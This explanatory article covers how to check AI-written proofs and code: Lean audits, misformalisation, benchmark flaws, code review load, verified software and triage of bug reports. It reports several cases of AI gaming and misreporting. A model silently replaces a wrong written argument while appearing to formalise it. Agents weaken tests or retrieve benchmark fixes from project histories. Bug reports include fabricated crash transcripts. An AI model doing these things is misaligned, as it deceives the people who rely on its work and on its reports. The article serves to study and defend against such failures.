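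Malicious code could falsify this list or add a theorem that the kernel never checked, so the auditor should check the compiled proof again with a separate program. The tool lean4checker reruns it through Lean's own kernel, which exposes tampering. Lean4Lean and nanoda are independent implementations of the kernel's rules, so they also protect against bugs in the kernel. The developers of Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq, keep a public list of critical bugs of this kind, some of which allowed users to prove a contradiction. A human author is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, but an AI system that tries thousands of variants until one passes is more likely to, so a second checker is worth the small effort. None of the failures described below came from the kernel.

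The auditor can skip the proof, but still has to read the final statement and every definition it depends on. For some theorems this is very little. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's recent Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem runs to 13 million lines. The theorem's statement involves only whole numbers and their powers, and fits on one line. Other statements rest on long chains of definitions. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a theorem about Brownian motion with 227 items in its chain, from which a software tool selected 14 for people to check. The auditor has to read the definitions themselves, not just their names, because a definition with a reassuring name may leave out an important condition.

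Finally, the auditor compares the statement and each definition with the paper, one condition at a time. One of the manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 concerns a two-dimensional complex, a shape built from triangles. Qiu and colleagues point out that the manuscript's Lean version doesn't require the complex to be two-dimensional. OpenAI acknowledges this in its notes on the formalisation's scope, so an auditor should look for such notes early.

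It is safer still if people write the formal statement before any AI tries to prove it. The public leaderboard LeanEval works this way for the 50 theorems in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. Entrants cannot alter the statements, and the site checks each proof for extra axioms in an isolated environment.

### A theorem that claims less than its English version

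Bastounis and colleagues give an example that in simplified form reads as follows. Let n be the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, and let r = 1/(n + 1). Then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The equation looks harmless, but there is no such n. Zero counts as a natural number here, so every natural number is the sum of itself and zero. The English text is therefore wrong, because it takes for granted that n exists. Lean nevertheless accepts this version:

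```
def NotSum (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n
noncomputable def n₀ : ℕ := sInf {n | NotSum n}
noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (n₀ + 1)
theorem square : (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2*r + 1 := by ring
```

The function sInf returns the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Here the set is empty, so n₀ is 0, r is 1, and both sides of the equation equal 4. The Lean theorem is true but weaker than the English one, which also implies that a number with the stated property exists.

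Functions in Lean have to return a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns default values where a function would normally be undefined. Dividing by zero, for instance, gives zero. An auditor should therefore look for a separate proof of existence wherever a statement mentions "the smallest", "the limit" or "the inverse". Trying to prove a special case, or its negation, is also a good test. In this example, it takes a line or two to prove that no number has the property.

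A similar fault occurred in FormalSLT, a Lean project on statistical learning that Qiu and colleagues examined. One theorem concerned a quantity that changes by random steps whose average, given everything known so far, is zero. An early version of the Lean definition also required each step to be known in advance. A step known in advance equals its own average, so every step had to be zero, and the theorem covered only quantities that never change. The developers later corrected the definition.

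### The written proof can still be wrong

A proof that passes this audit shows more reliably than any referee could that the formal statement follows from the standard axioms. If the formal statement accurately expresses the theorem, the theorem is true, but the argument in the accompanying paper may still be wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate the difference with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of this fact, based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the claim that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0 this product is −1, but p(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is nonnegative on that range. They asked the model to write "this argument" as a Lean proof that compiles. It found the correct factorisation and returned a correct Lean proof of the theorem. Anyone who thought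 the successful check confirmed the original argument would have accepted a wrong proof.

This is a natural result of how AI systems formalise proofs. The system writes a Lean proof using the text as a guide, submits it to Lean and revises it until Lean accepts it. This loop doesn't test whether the Lean proof still follows the text. If the written argument is wrong, the system can only succeed by departing from it. Math, Inc.'s systems can likewise correct minor errors in papers, according to Scientific American. Such repairs are useful as long as the system reports them.

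### The Navier–Stokes mismatch

Bastounis and colleagues, the team led by Hansen, found that the Lean version of OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper also differs from the text. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the two side by side, so a reader could easily assume that the Lean code checks the paper.

The team's main example is Lemma 8.6, which deals with an equation Nφ = F on a torus, a square with its opposite edges joined. N measures how fast a function changes in a fixed direction, and N⁻¹F is the solution φ. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest size of F and its derivatives up to order m. The lemma limits how rough the solution can be:

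Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K are numbers that don't depend on F. The paper's bound uses four more derivatives of F than it controls in the solution, and the Lean bound uses five. The Lean bound is weaker because ‖F‖ₘ₊₅ is at least as large as ‖F‖ₘ₊₄.

The extra derivative comes from a different way of adding up waves. Both proofs split F into waves with frequencies k. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives enlarges it by about (1 + |k|)^m. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its wave at frequency k has a size of at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−(m+4). Multiplying the three factors gives

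(1 + |k|) × (1 + |k|)^m × (1 + |k|)^−(m+4) = (1 + |k|)^−3.

In two dimensions, the number of waves with a frequency of about s grows in proportion to s. Each contributes about s^−3, so together they contribute about s × s^−3 = s^−2, and the sum over all s is finite. Four extra derivatives are therefore enough, provided the earlier bound on the first factor holds. The Lean proof uses five, which reduces each wave's contribution to about s^−4 and makes the sum converge more easily. This means the Lean check doesn't cover the paper's version of the lemma, but the mismatch doesn't point to a mistake in the paper.

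In the other example, the paper and the Lean proof give different bounds on pressure near the edge of a large region and prove them by different methods. The paper's bound depends on the local size of the difference between two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and neither bound can simply replace the other.

Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking, and that OpenAI has confirmed it. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about each passage, it described the differences in a little over three minutes, but they had told it where to look and what they suspected.

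OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times. This is plausible because, in the account Willison quotes, the agents found their solution before GPT-6 Astra formalised it, so GPT-6 Astra had ample opportunity to introduce a new argument. OpenAI's code repository describes the Lean files as formalisations of the paper's "results", which is accurate if "results" means only the main theorems.

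Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. They say that this kind of formalisation "may offer no confidence" in a written argument. That goes a little too far, because a faithful Lean proof of the main theorem at least shows that the theorem is true. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative bound still has to check the paper's proof of it, as they would without the Lean code.

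The exact statement also matters, because Lean can confirm a theorem but can't establish whether it answers the question people wanted answered. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes solution, for example, is for the forced version of the problem, in which something outside the fluid pushes on it, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems eligible for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole.

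A Lean check also doesn't help anyone understand the proof. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believe the Navier–Stokes proof is technically correct, but Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stands. The Lean files are not much easier to learn from. Human authors usually introduce an intermediate claim because it shortens the argument. Aryal found that 40% of OpenAI's Lean proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% of the proofs in Mathlib.

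### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also make the theoretical claim that no AI system can translate all mathematical text faithfully. Their argument generalises the example of the number n that doesn't exist. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. No algorithm can tell, for every such equation, whether n exists. This would be true even if the algorithm could solve the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. They say a faithful translator has to refuse the text when n does not exist, so no algorithm can always translate faithfully.

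The result covers every possible text, including equations constructed to be undecidable, so it doesn't show that translators must often fail on the papers mathematicians write. A similar theorem rules out a program that decides every mathematical question, but AI systems still prove many theorems. The conclusion also depends on requiring the translator to refuse. The translator could instead write "such an n exists, and the equation holds", which preserves the meaning whether or not n exists, and leave the existence claim for someone to prove.

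The practical examples don't depend on the theorem. A careful reader can see that a factorisation has changed or that a 4 has become a 5. A better practical reason for caution is Meta's attempt, in spring 2026, to translate 26 textbooks into Lean. Bastounis and colleagues recount that Meta announced 45,000 verified declarations and said it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, a participant in an online discussion among Lean users, looked through that book and could not find a single formalised statement without a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. The criticism came from a few expert readers rather than a systematic audit, but so many errors are hard to explain as occasional slips.

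### How often formal statements are wrong

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* gives the best available figure for errors in careful human formalisation. A team that included experienced Lean users wrote the 50 statements by hand over ten months and reviewed each one in depth, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search for errors. The models found mistakes in the team's formalisation of 11 statements, or 22% (95% confidence interval about 12% to 36%). For seven other papers, they found missing assumptions in the published theorems, and for the remaining 32 they found nothing of mathematical significance.

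The true error rate before the AI audits may have been higher than 22%, since the audits could have missed some errors, although nobody has reported another since the release. The team also began with the easiest statements. Mathlib already contained every definition needed for 36 of the 50, and statements that need new definitions offer more opportunities for mistakes. However, the 22% includes errors of any severity, and some may have affected only unusual cases.

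The seven faulty source papers create a different difficulty, because a formal statement that copied their wording exactly would be false. One theorem puts an upper limit on a positive number, using the logarithm of a quantity ℓ. If ℓ = 1, the logarithm is zero and so is the limit, which is impossible for a positive number. The formal version must therefore require ℓ to be at least 2. An auditor will find some differences from the paper that are improvements, and may have to ask the authors what they meant, as the team did.

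The dataset paper also gives figures for FormalConjectures, a collection of mostly open problems stated in Lean. By 2 October 2026 it contained 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations. The ratio of fixes to statements is 14%, but this is not an error rate because one statement may need several fixes and one fix may correct several statements. The fixes also cover the project's whole history, while the statements include recent additions that hardly anyone has examined. Undiscovered errors are not counted. The figures show that misformalisation is common enough to need continual repair, even in a public project whose purpose is to state problems correctly.

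### Using AI models to find mismatches

Qiu and colleagues tested how well AI models can judge whether a Lean statement matches its informal version. They collected 197 cases from 18 Lean projects, each with an informal statement, its Lean version and the definitions it depends on. The statements did not match in 110 cases, so a model that called every case a mismatch would be right 56% of the time. The most common fault, in 48 of the mismatches, was a difference in the conditions under which the theorem applies, though people have yet to confirm this classification.

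| Model | Prompt | Correct verdicts | Share of mismatches found | Precision of mismatch verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | short | 83% | 81% | 88% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | structured | 75% | 93% | 72% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | structured | 78% | 76% | 86% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | structured | 65% | 56% | 80% |

The last two columns leave out the few cases in which a model gave no usable verdict. With the short prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol missed about one mismatch in five. With the structured prompt, which asks for a step-by-step comparison, it missed about one in fourteen but wrongly flagged nearly half of the faithful statements. For a theorem that other work will depend on, the extra false alarms are probably worth accepting, because each one requires only a second look.

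An auditor mainly needs to know how often a statement is faithful when the model finds nothing wrong with it. The published figures imply a rate of 78% with the short prompt and 85% with the structured one, but more than half of the statements in this test were faulty. If 22% were faulty, as in the *Annals* project, and the model performed equally well, about 6% of the statements it passed with the short prompt would still be wrong. That is much lower than 22%, but too high for anyone who plans to build on a theorem without reading its formal statement.

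The scores may also overstate the model's accuracy. GPT-6 Astra proposed the reference answers, and people judged only the cases it was unsure about. GPT-6.1 Sol comes from the same company and may share some of Astra's mistakes, which the test would then count as correct. With the structured prompt, Sol correctly reported a mismatch in 101 cases, and Astra judged that Sol's reasons agreed with the reference explanation in 92 of them. In one of the other nine, Sol rejected an unfaithful translation but dismissed the actual fault with a false claim about algebra. Correcting only what Sol objected to would have left that fault in place.

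## Checking AI-written code

Most software comes without a proof that it is correct, so anyone who wants to rely on AI-written code has to combine several weaker checks, each of which finds only some kinds of fault. Developers first write down what the code should do and test it on cases the model has not seen. A reviewer then reads the change, and automatic tools search it for faults. Finally, the developers release the code to a few users at a time and watch for failures.

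### The specification and the tests

Suppose a company asks an AI system for a function that splits a bill, in whole cents, among n people. The model returns this Python code:

```
def split(cents, n):
    shares = [cents // n] * n
    shares[-1] += cents % n
    return shares
```

The function divides the total by n, rounds down, and adds any leftover cents to the last person's share. The company has three tests. Splitting 100 cents among four people should give four shares of 25, splitting 100 among three should give 33, 33 and 34, and splitting 101 among four should give 25, 25, 25 and 26. The code passes all three.

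The code is still wrong, because it splits a bill fairly only when the division leaves a remainder of zero or one cent, as it does in all three tests. If seven people split 100 cents, six of them pay 14 and the last pays 16, although two people could have paid 15 each. If 1,000 people split a bill of $19.99, the last one pays ten dollars and everyone else pays one cent.

A specification for this function needs at least three conditions: there are exactly n shares, they add up to the total, and no two differ by more than one cent. Without the first condition, a program could return the whole bill as a single share. The code above meets the first two conditions for any group of at least one person but breaks the third. It is best to write the conditions before seeing any code, because someone reading a plausible program can easily come to believe that it does what they meant. But a specification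 can't catch a problem its author didn't think of, and this one doesn't cover a group of zero people.

Somebody should then write tests from the specification and keep them where the model can't read or change them. Coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands by themselves, usually run whatever tests they can find and revise the code until it passes. Passing those tests is weak evidence that the code is correct, since the agent may have fitted the code to them. If someone pastes a hidden test into a prompt to explain a failure, the developer needs a new hidden test to check the repair.

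A computer can generate many random bills, run the function on each and check the three conditions. If 300 random bills all pass, the developer can be 95% confident that the code fails on fewer than 1% of bills drawn in the same way. That confidence doesn't extend to bills drawn differently. For example, testing only bills with at most two people would never expose the fault, because the leftover would always be zero or one cent.

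Human programmers make such mistakes too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes an example from Django, a popular framework for building websites. Django checked usernames against a pattern meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols, but the pattern also accepted a name followed by a line break. It ended with a dollar sign, which in Python matches the end of the text but also matches just before a final line break. Tests with ordinary valid and invalid usernames would all have passed.

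### Review, static analysis and fuzzing

Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that others can read and discuss before it becomes part of the project. A reviewer can notice that the code solves the wrong problem, duplicates something the project already has or removes a safety check. It helps to read the changes to the tests first, because an AI agent can make a failing test pass by weakening it.

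Reviewers tend to miss faults in code that looks familiar, and they miss more in longer changes. Many would approve the bill-splitting function at a glance. Its fault is that one person pays the whole leftover, which can be as much as n − 1 cents. A reviewer who asked how large the leftover can get would find it.

Static analysis tools examine code without running it. They are good at finding faults with a recognisable form, such as a variable that the program uses before giving it a value, or a database query that includes text typed by a user. They work without a description of what the code is meant to do, so on the bill-splitting function they could at most warn that n might be zero.

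Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes, endless loops and memory errors. A fuzzer would soon try n = 0 and crash the function. It would not report the unfair shares, because the function returns a list of numbers without crashing. If the developer adds the specification's three conditions as an automatic check, the fuzzer can detect wrong answers as well as crashes. Even splitting 5 cents among three people would then reveal the fault, because the code returns 1, 1 and 3.

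Fuzzing can still miss a fault that only one rare input triggers. Many fuzzers therefore record which parts of the program each input reaches and build new inputs from the ones that reached parts no earlier input had.

### Releasing in stages

Some faults appear only with real users, real data and other software running alongside. A staged release exposes a small share of users to them first. Suppose that a service handles a million requests a day, the new version receives 1% of them, and a fault affects one request in 10,000. The new version then handles 10,000 requests on the first day, so the chance that the fault occurs at least once is

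1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

After three days, it is about 95%. CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update had no such stage, and the company took about 75 minutes to withdraw it.

A staged release only helps if somebody notices the failure and can undo the change quickly. It also misses faults that depend on a date, such as the end of the tax year, and faults that take longer than the trial to do damage.

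After the full release, developers can count reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) and incidents, and trace each one to the change that caused it. This gives them an error rate for their own projects, but it includes only the faults people noticed. A customer who pays two cents too much will probably never complain, so the bill-splitting function could run for years without a revert.

### Why test scores mislead

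AI companies usually report a model's coding ability as the share of tasks on which its code passes a set of tests. SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used collections of such tasks, has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. Each problem pairs the description of an issue with tests from the pull request that originally resolved it. The model receives the description and the code from before the fix, but not the tests, and its solution has to pass all of them.

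In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 problems, which is 59.4% of those audited and about 16% of the full set. OpenAI did not audit the problems that o3 solved reliably.

In 49 of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One problem was to improve a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", which the description doesn't mention, so a working solution that gave the function a different name failed. In another 26 problems, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention. For example, the developers of the mathematics library SymPy had resolved three issues in one pull request.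 The problem description covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

These flaws lower models' scores, while exposure to the answers during training raises them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter named "edit_only", which the problem description doesn't clearly call for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. Scores on this benchmark therefore contain errors in both directions, and nobody can work out a model's real success rate from them.

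OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation too later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review with a final human judgement found 200 of the tasks (27.4%) broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. This is a narrower category than broken tasks, which also include those that are too easy to pass.

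If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, 65.9% are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 14% of the total. It may have guessed or remembered the hidden requirements, or the tests may have been too weak. The engineers named weak tests as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks. This flaw matters most to someone who plans to use the code, because it lets an incomplete solution pass.

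Models can also pass by looking up the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, or records of past changes. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, describes an experiment by the coding-tool company Cursor. In 63% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved, it had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web. When Cursor blocked access to both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

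The model's score fell by only 14 points, although the retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score. It could evidently solve most of those tasks without looking up the fixes, though it may have remembered some from training. Cursor also sells a competing model, but that model's score dropped by a similar amount. Anyone who tests a model on their own past bugs should likewise remove the later project history and block internet access.

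### Code that passes the tests but fails review

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked whether the people who run open-source projects would accept patches that pass the tests. In its study *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted.

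They accepted only 68% of those human patches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the pass rate on the tests, compared with 35 points before it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have gone into the projects.

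Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which a developer could fix without changing what the code does. Other patches passed every test but didn't solve the problem or broke something else. Maintainers also rejected about a third of the human patches, which shows that they disagree with each other and with their predecessors, so a rejection doesn't prove that a patch is faulty.

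The models were at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. METR says that better instructions and feedback could resolve many of the objections. But the maintainers also made acceptance easier by ignoring the usual requirement that a patch include tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The gap may have narrowed since then, but METR found weak signs that acceptance was improving more slowly than the test scores.

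METR also had maintainers review a few patches that had failed the tests, and they would have accepted a patch for only one of 27 issues. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's finding that many tests reject correct solutions may come from how OpenAI did its study. It deliberately picked problems that its model often failed, and its engineers judged whether a solution worked, not whether a project would want it.

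### Security flaws

Ordinary tests check that a program does what its users want, but few check what an attacker could make it do. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues gave coding agents 200 requests for new features from real open-source projects. They tested separately whether the code worked and whether it was secure. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the best agent produced working code for 61% of the requests, but code that was both working and secure for only 10.5%. About five in six of the working solutions therefore had a security flaw.

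The researchers had chosen requests on which human programmers had once introduced a vulnerability, so ordinary tasks should produce fewer flaws. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), by Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, also used tasks chosen for their risk. GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, completed programs in 89 risky situations, and about 40% of the 1,689 programs were vulnerable. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither rate applies to current ones. But code that works isn't necessarily secure, so developers need separate tests for misuse.

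### What happens when companies use it

The best field evidence on review comes from a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, or 2.09 times the earlier level. Some of that increase may have had causes other than AI. The researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month and attribute to AI a rise to about 1.5 times the earlier level.

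Reverts did not become more common as a share of all pull requests. The paper also describes the merge rate, the share of pull requests that the company accepted, as essentially flat, but a footnote gives a fall from 91% to 85%. Acceptance is in any case a poor measure of quality when the review itself has changed, and at this company it changed a lot:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
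|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

By the end, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. For every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 had no human review. By the end there were 310, and about 99 had no human review, roughly nine times as many as before.

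The stable revert rate is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, but weaker evidence that it held up, because someone has to notice a fault before anyone can revert the code, and fewer people were now reading it. He and colleagues had no data on incidents and say their measures miss defects and later maintenance problems. The company was also unusually well placed to benefit from AI, with unlimited budgets for the tools and many new projects. The researchers found no clear increase in output in projects that dated from before 2022.

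Public projects show a similar decline in human review where automation is heaviest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, so a few prolific people probably account for most of it. Among contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the review rate was below 30%.

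Reviewers also don't seem to focus on the changes that most need review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI were closed without an explicit review. About two-thirds came from people who did not own the code they were changing. Contributors with little ownership got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. For changes made without AI, the pattern was reversed.

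More code has not led to a matching increase in useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers who had adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, recorded 180% more code changes but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

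Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing pull requests. In their model, AI output is a poor substitute for that work, so even an unlimited supply of code would increase releases by only a limited amount. They measured quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, so the new apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

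### The burden on open-source maintainers

Open-source projects receive changes from anyone, while companies can decide how much code their employees submit. In October 2026, the Linux Foundation published *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026), a survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. It reports an estimate that 25% of incoming pull requests are AI slop, rising to 31% in projects with more than 50 contributors. In those larger projects, 64% of maintainers said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer.

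The 25% is an average of guesses by 111 respondents, as Rudra (2026) points out in *Red Hat Funded a Report*. The foundation recruited them through its newsletters and partners, including Red Hat, which sponsored the study. Maintainers who are tired of slop may have been more likely to answer, and maintainers in general can't always tell whether AI wrote a bad submission. The estimate is therefore a poor measure of how much slop there is, though it is good evidence that maintainers feel overloaded.

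*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that six in ten surveyed contributors say they read AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it. About one in five say they never mention that they used AI. However, the people who answer surveys are unlikely to be the ones sending most of the slop. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop and found that submitters had disclosed AI use in only 14% of them.

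The number of marked submissions peaked in May 2026. Projects rarely accepted them and typically closed them within three days, most often without giving a reason. When maintainers did explain, their reasons ranged from code that would not build to a feeling that it looked like AI. Closing submissions quickly saves maintainers time, but some of the rejected changes may have been useful fixes.

About a quarter of the projects in the Linux Foundation survey have no way to check AI-assisted contributions, and 32% have no policy on them and don't plan one. A rule that asks contributors to disclose AI use depends on their honesty. Projects can more easily enforce a rule that every change must include a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, because a machine can check it before a maintainer reads the change.

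### Programs with machine-checked proofs

Proving that code meets its specification is the surest way to reduce the work of reviewing it. The proof covers every input, including the ones nobody thought to test. Until recently, this took so much expert labour that people did it only for small, important programs.

The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls what every other program on the machine can do. In 2009, a team in Australia led by Gerwin Klein completed a proof that about 8,700 lines of seL4's C code behave exactly as a formal specification describes. The proof ran to some 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of code, and took roughly 20 person-years. Klein and colleagues report in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) that testing and early use had revealed 16 defects in the code, and the proof revealed another 144.

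CompCert, a compiler by the French computer scientist Xavier Leroy, translates source code into instructions for a processor. A fault in a compiler can make a correct program behave wrongly. Leroy used the proof assistant Rocq to prove that CompCert's translation preserves the meaning of the source program.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ordinary compilers on random programs. They found more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code. The few faults they found in CompCert were outside its proved parts. After its developers fixed those, the researchers found no more wrong code in six years of processor time. This is strong independent evidence that a proof can remove a whole class of faults.

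AI systems can now do much of the work of writing programs and their proofs. In the vericoding benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, existing language models wrote a program with an accepted proof for 82% of the specifications in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs, and 27% of those in Lean. These rates include programs that met only a weak specification, such as the sorting program that always returned an empty list.

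A larger example followed in early 2026. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) how his colleague Kim Morrison had Claude rewrite zlib in Lean with little human guidance. Zlib is a library that compresses data, and a great deal of other software depends on it. The Lean version passed the original library's tests. Claude also proved that compressing data and then decompressing the result gives back the original, at every compression level:

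decompress(compress(x)) = x

### What the proof leaves out

The equation is short enough for anyone to read, so it is easy to see what it leaves out. A program that returned its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy it without compressing anything. The equation also doesn't cover inputs to "decompress" that did not come from "compress", such as damaged files or files made by an attacker, and it doesn't limit how much time or memory the program uses. This difference between what people need and what the specification requires is the specification gap. To close it, people have to add more conditions and prove that the program meets them.

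A proof also depends on a trusted base, the parts of the system that must work correctly for the proof to apply to the running program. For a program in Lean, the trusted base includes Lean's kernel and compiler, the runtime (supporting code that manages memory while the program runs), the operating system and the processor.

Kiran Gopinathan found faults of this kind in the Lean version of zlib. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), he reports using an AI agent to fuzz the library. After more than 100 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code. But the library also contains a zip archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. It used the size stated in a file without checking it, so a tiny file could make the program request an enormous amount of memory and fail.

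The other fault was in Lean's runtime. To reserve memory for a block of data, the runtime added the length of the data to the size of a short header. The sum was stored in a fixed number of bits, so if it was too large, it wrapped round to a small number. The runtime then reserved too little memory, and the program wrote past the end of it. The proof was valid, but it assumed that the runtime handles memory correctly.

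CompCert had a similar fault. For one type of processor, it produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but that instruction can only hold numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The proof could not rule out this mistake because it relied on a formal description of the processor that left out the limit.

Further proofs can shrink the trusted base. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler worked correctly, but in 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein published a method for proving that the compiled program matches the C code. The seL4 proofs still assume that the processor works correctly, and they don't rule out timing leaks, in which an attacker learns a secret by measuring how long an operation takes.

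Someone who receives a verified program should therefore ask for the exact theorem and a list of everything the proof assumes. They can then focus the usual tests, review and fuzzing on the unproved parts, especially code that reads files or messages from untrusted sources. An attacker could have got into the Lean version of zlib through unproved code of this kind.

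## Sorting AI-written bug reports

A project can't safely ignore a stranger's report of a security hole the way it can turn down a stranger's code change. If the report is right, users stay exposed until somebody fixes the flaw, and an attacker may find it in the meantime. Someone therefore has to triage each report, which means reading it and deciding whether it is real, how serious it is and what to do about it.

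The best-documented example is curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. It has about 180,000 lines of code and perhaps 30 billion installations, and in 2025 its security team had seven members. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on the reports the project receives.

### How to triage a report

In May 2025, somebody reported a "novel exploit" in the way curl handles HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, recounts that the report looked credible. It included a demonstration of the attack, a description of the test environment and the output of a debugger, a tool that shows the state of a program when it crashes. The first thing to check is whether the code named in a report exists in the version named, and the function named in this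 one did not. A search would have shown that in a minute, but Stenberg, curl's lead developer, was new to such reports and spent far too long on this one.

The next step is to try to make the program crash in the way described. In his slides for a talk in October 2026, Stenberg (*High volume AI vulnerability reports*) says that the debugger session and the contents of the processor's registers in one such report were also made up, and that the crash doesn't happen. A transcript of a crash is therefore no evidence that the crash occurred. The team needs a reproducer, a script or small program that triggers the fault on its own machines. They should run it in isolation, because a stranger wrote it, and check that the fault lies in the project, because a test program that misuses a library can crash even if the library works correctly.

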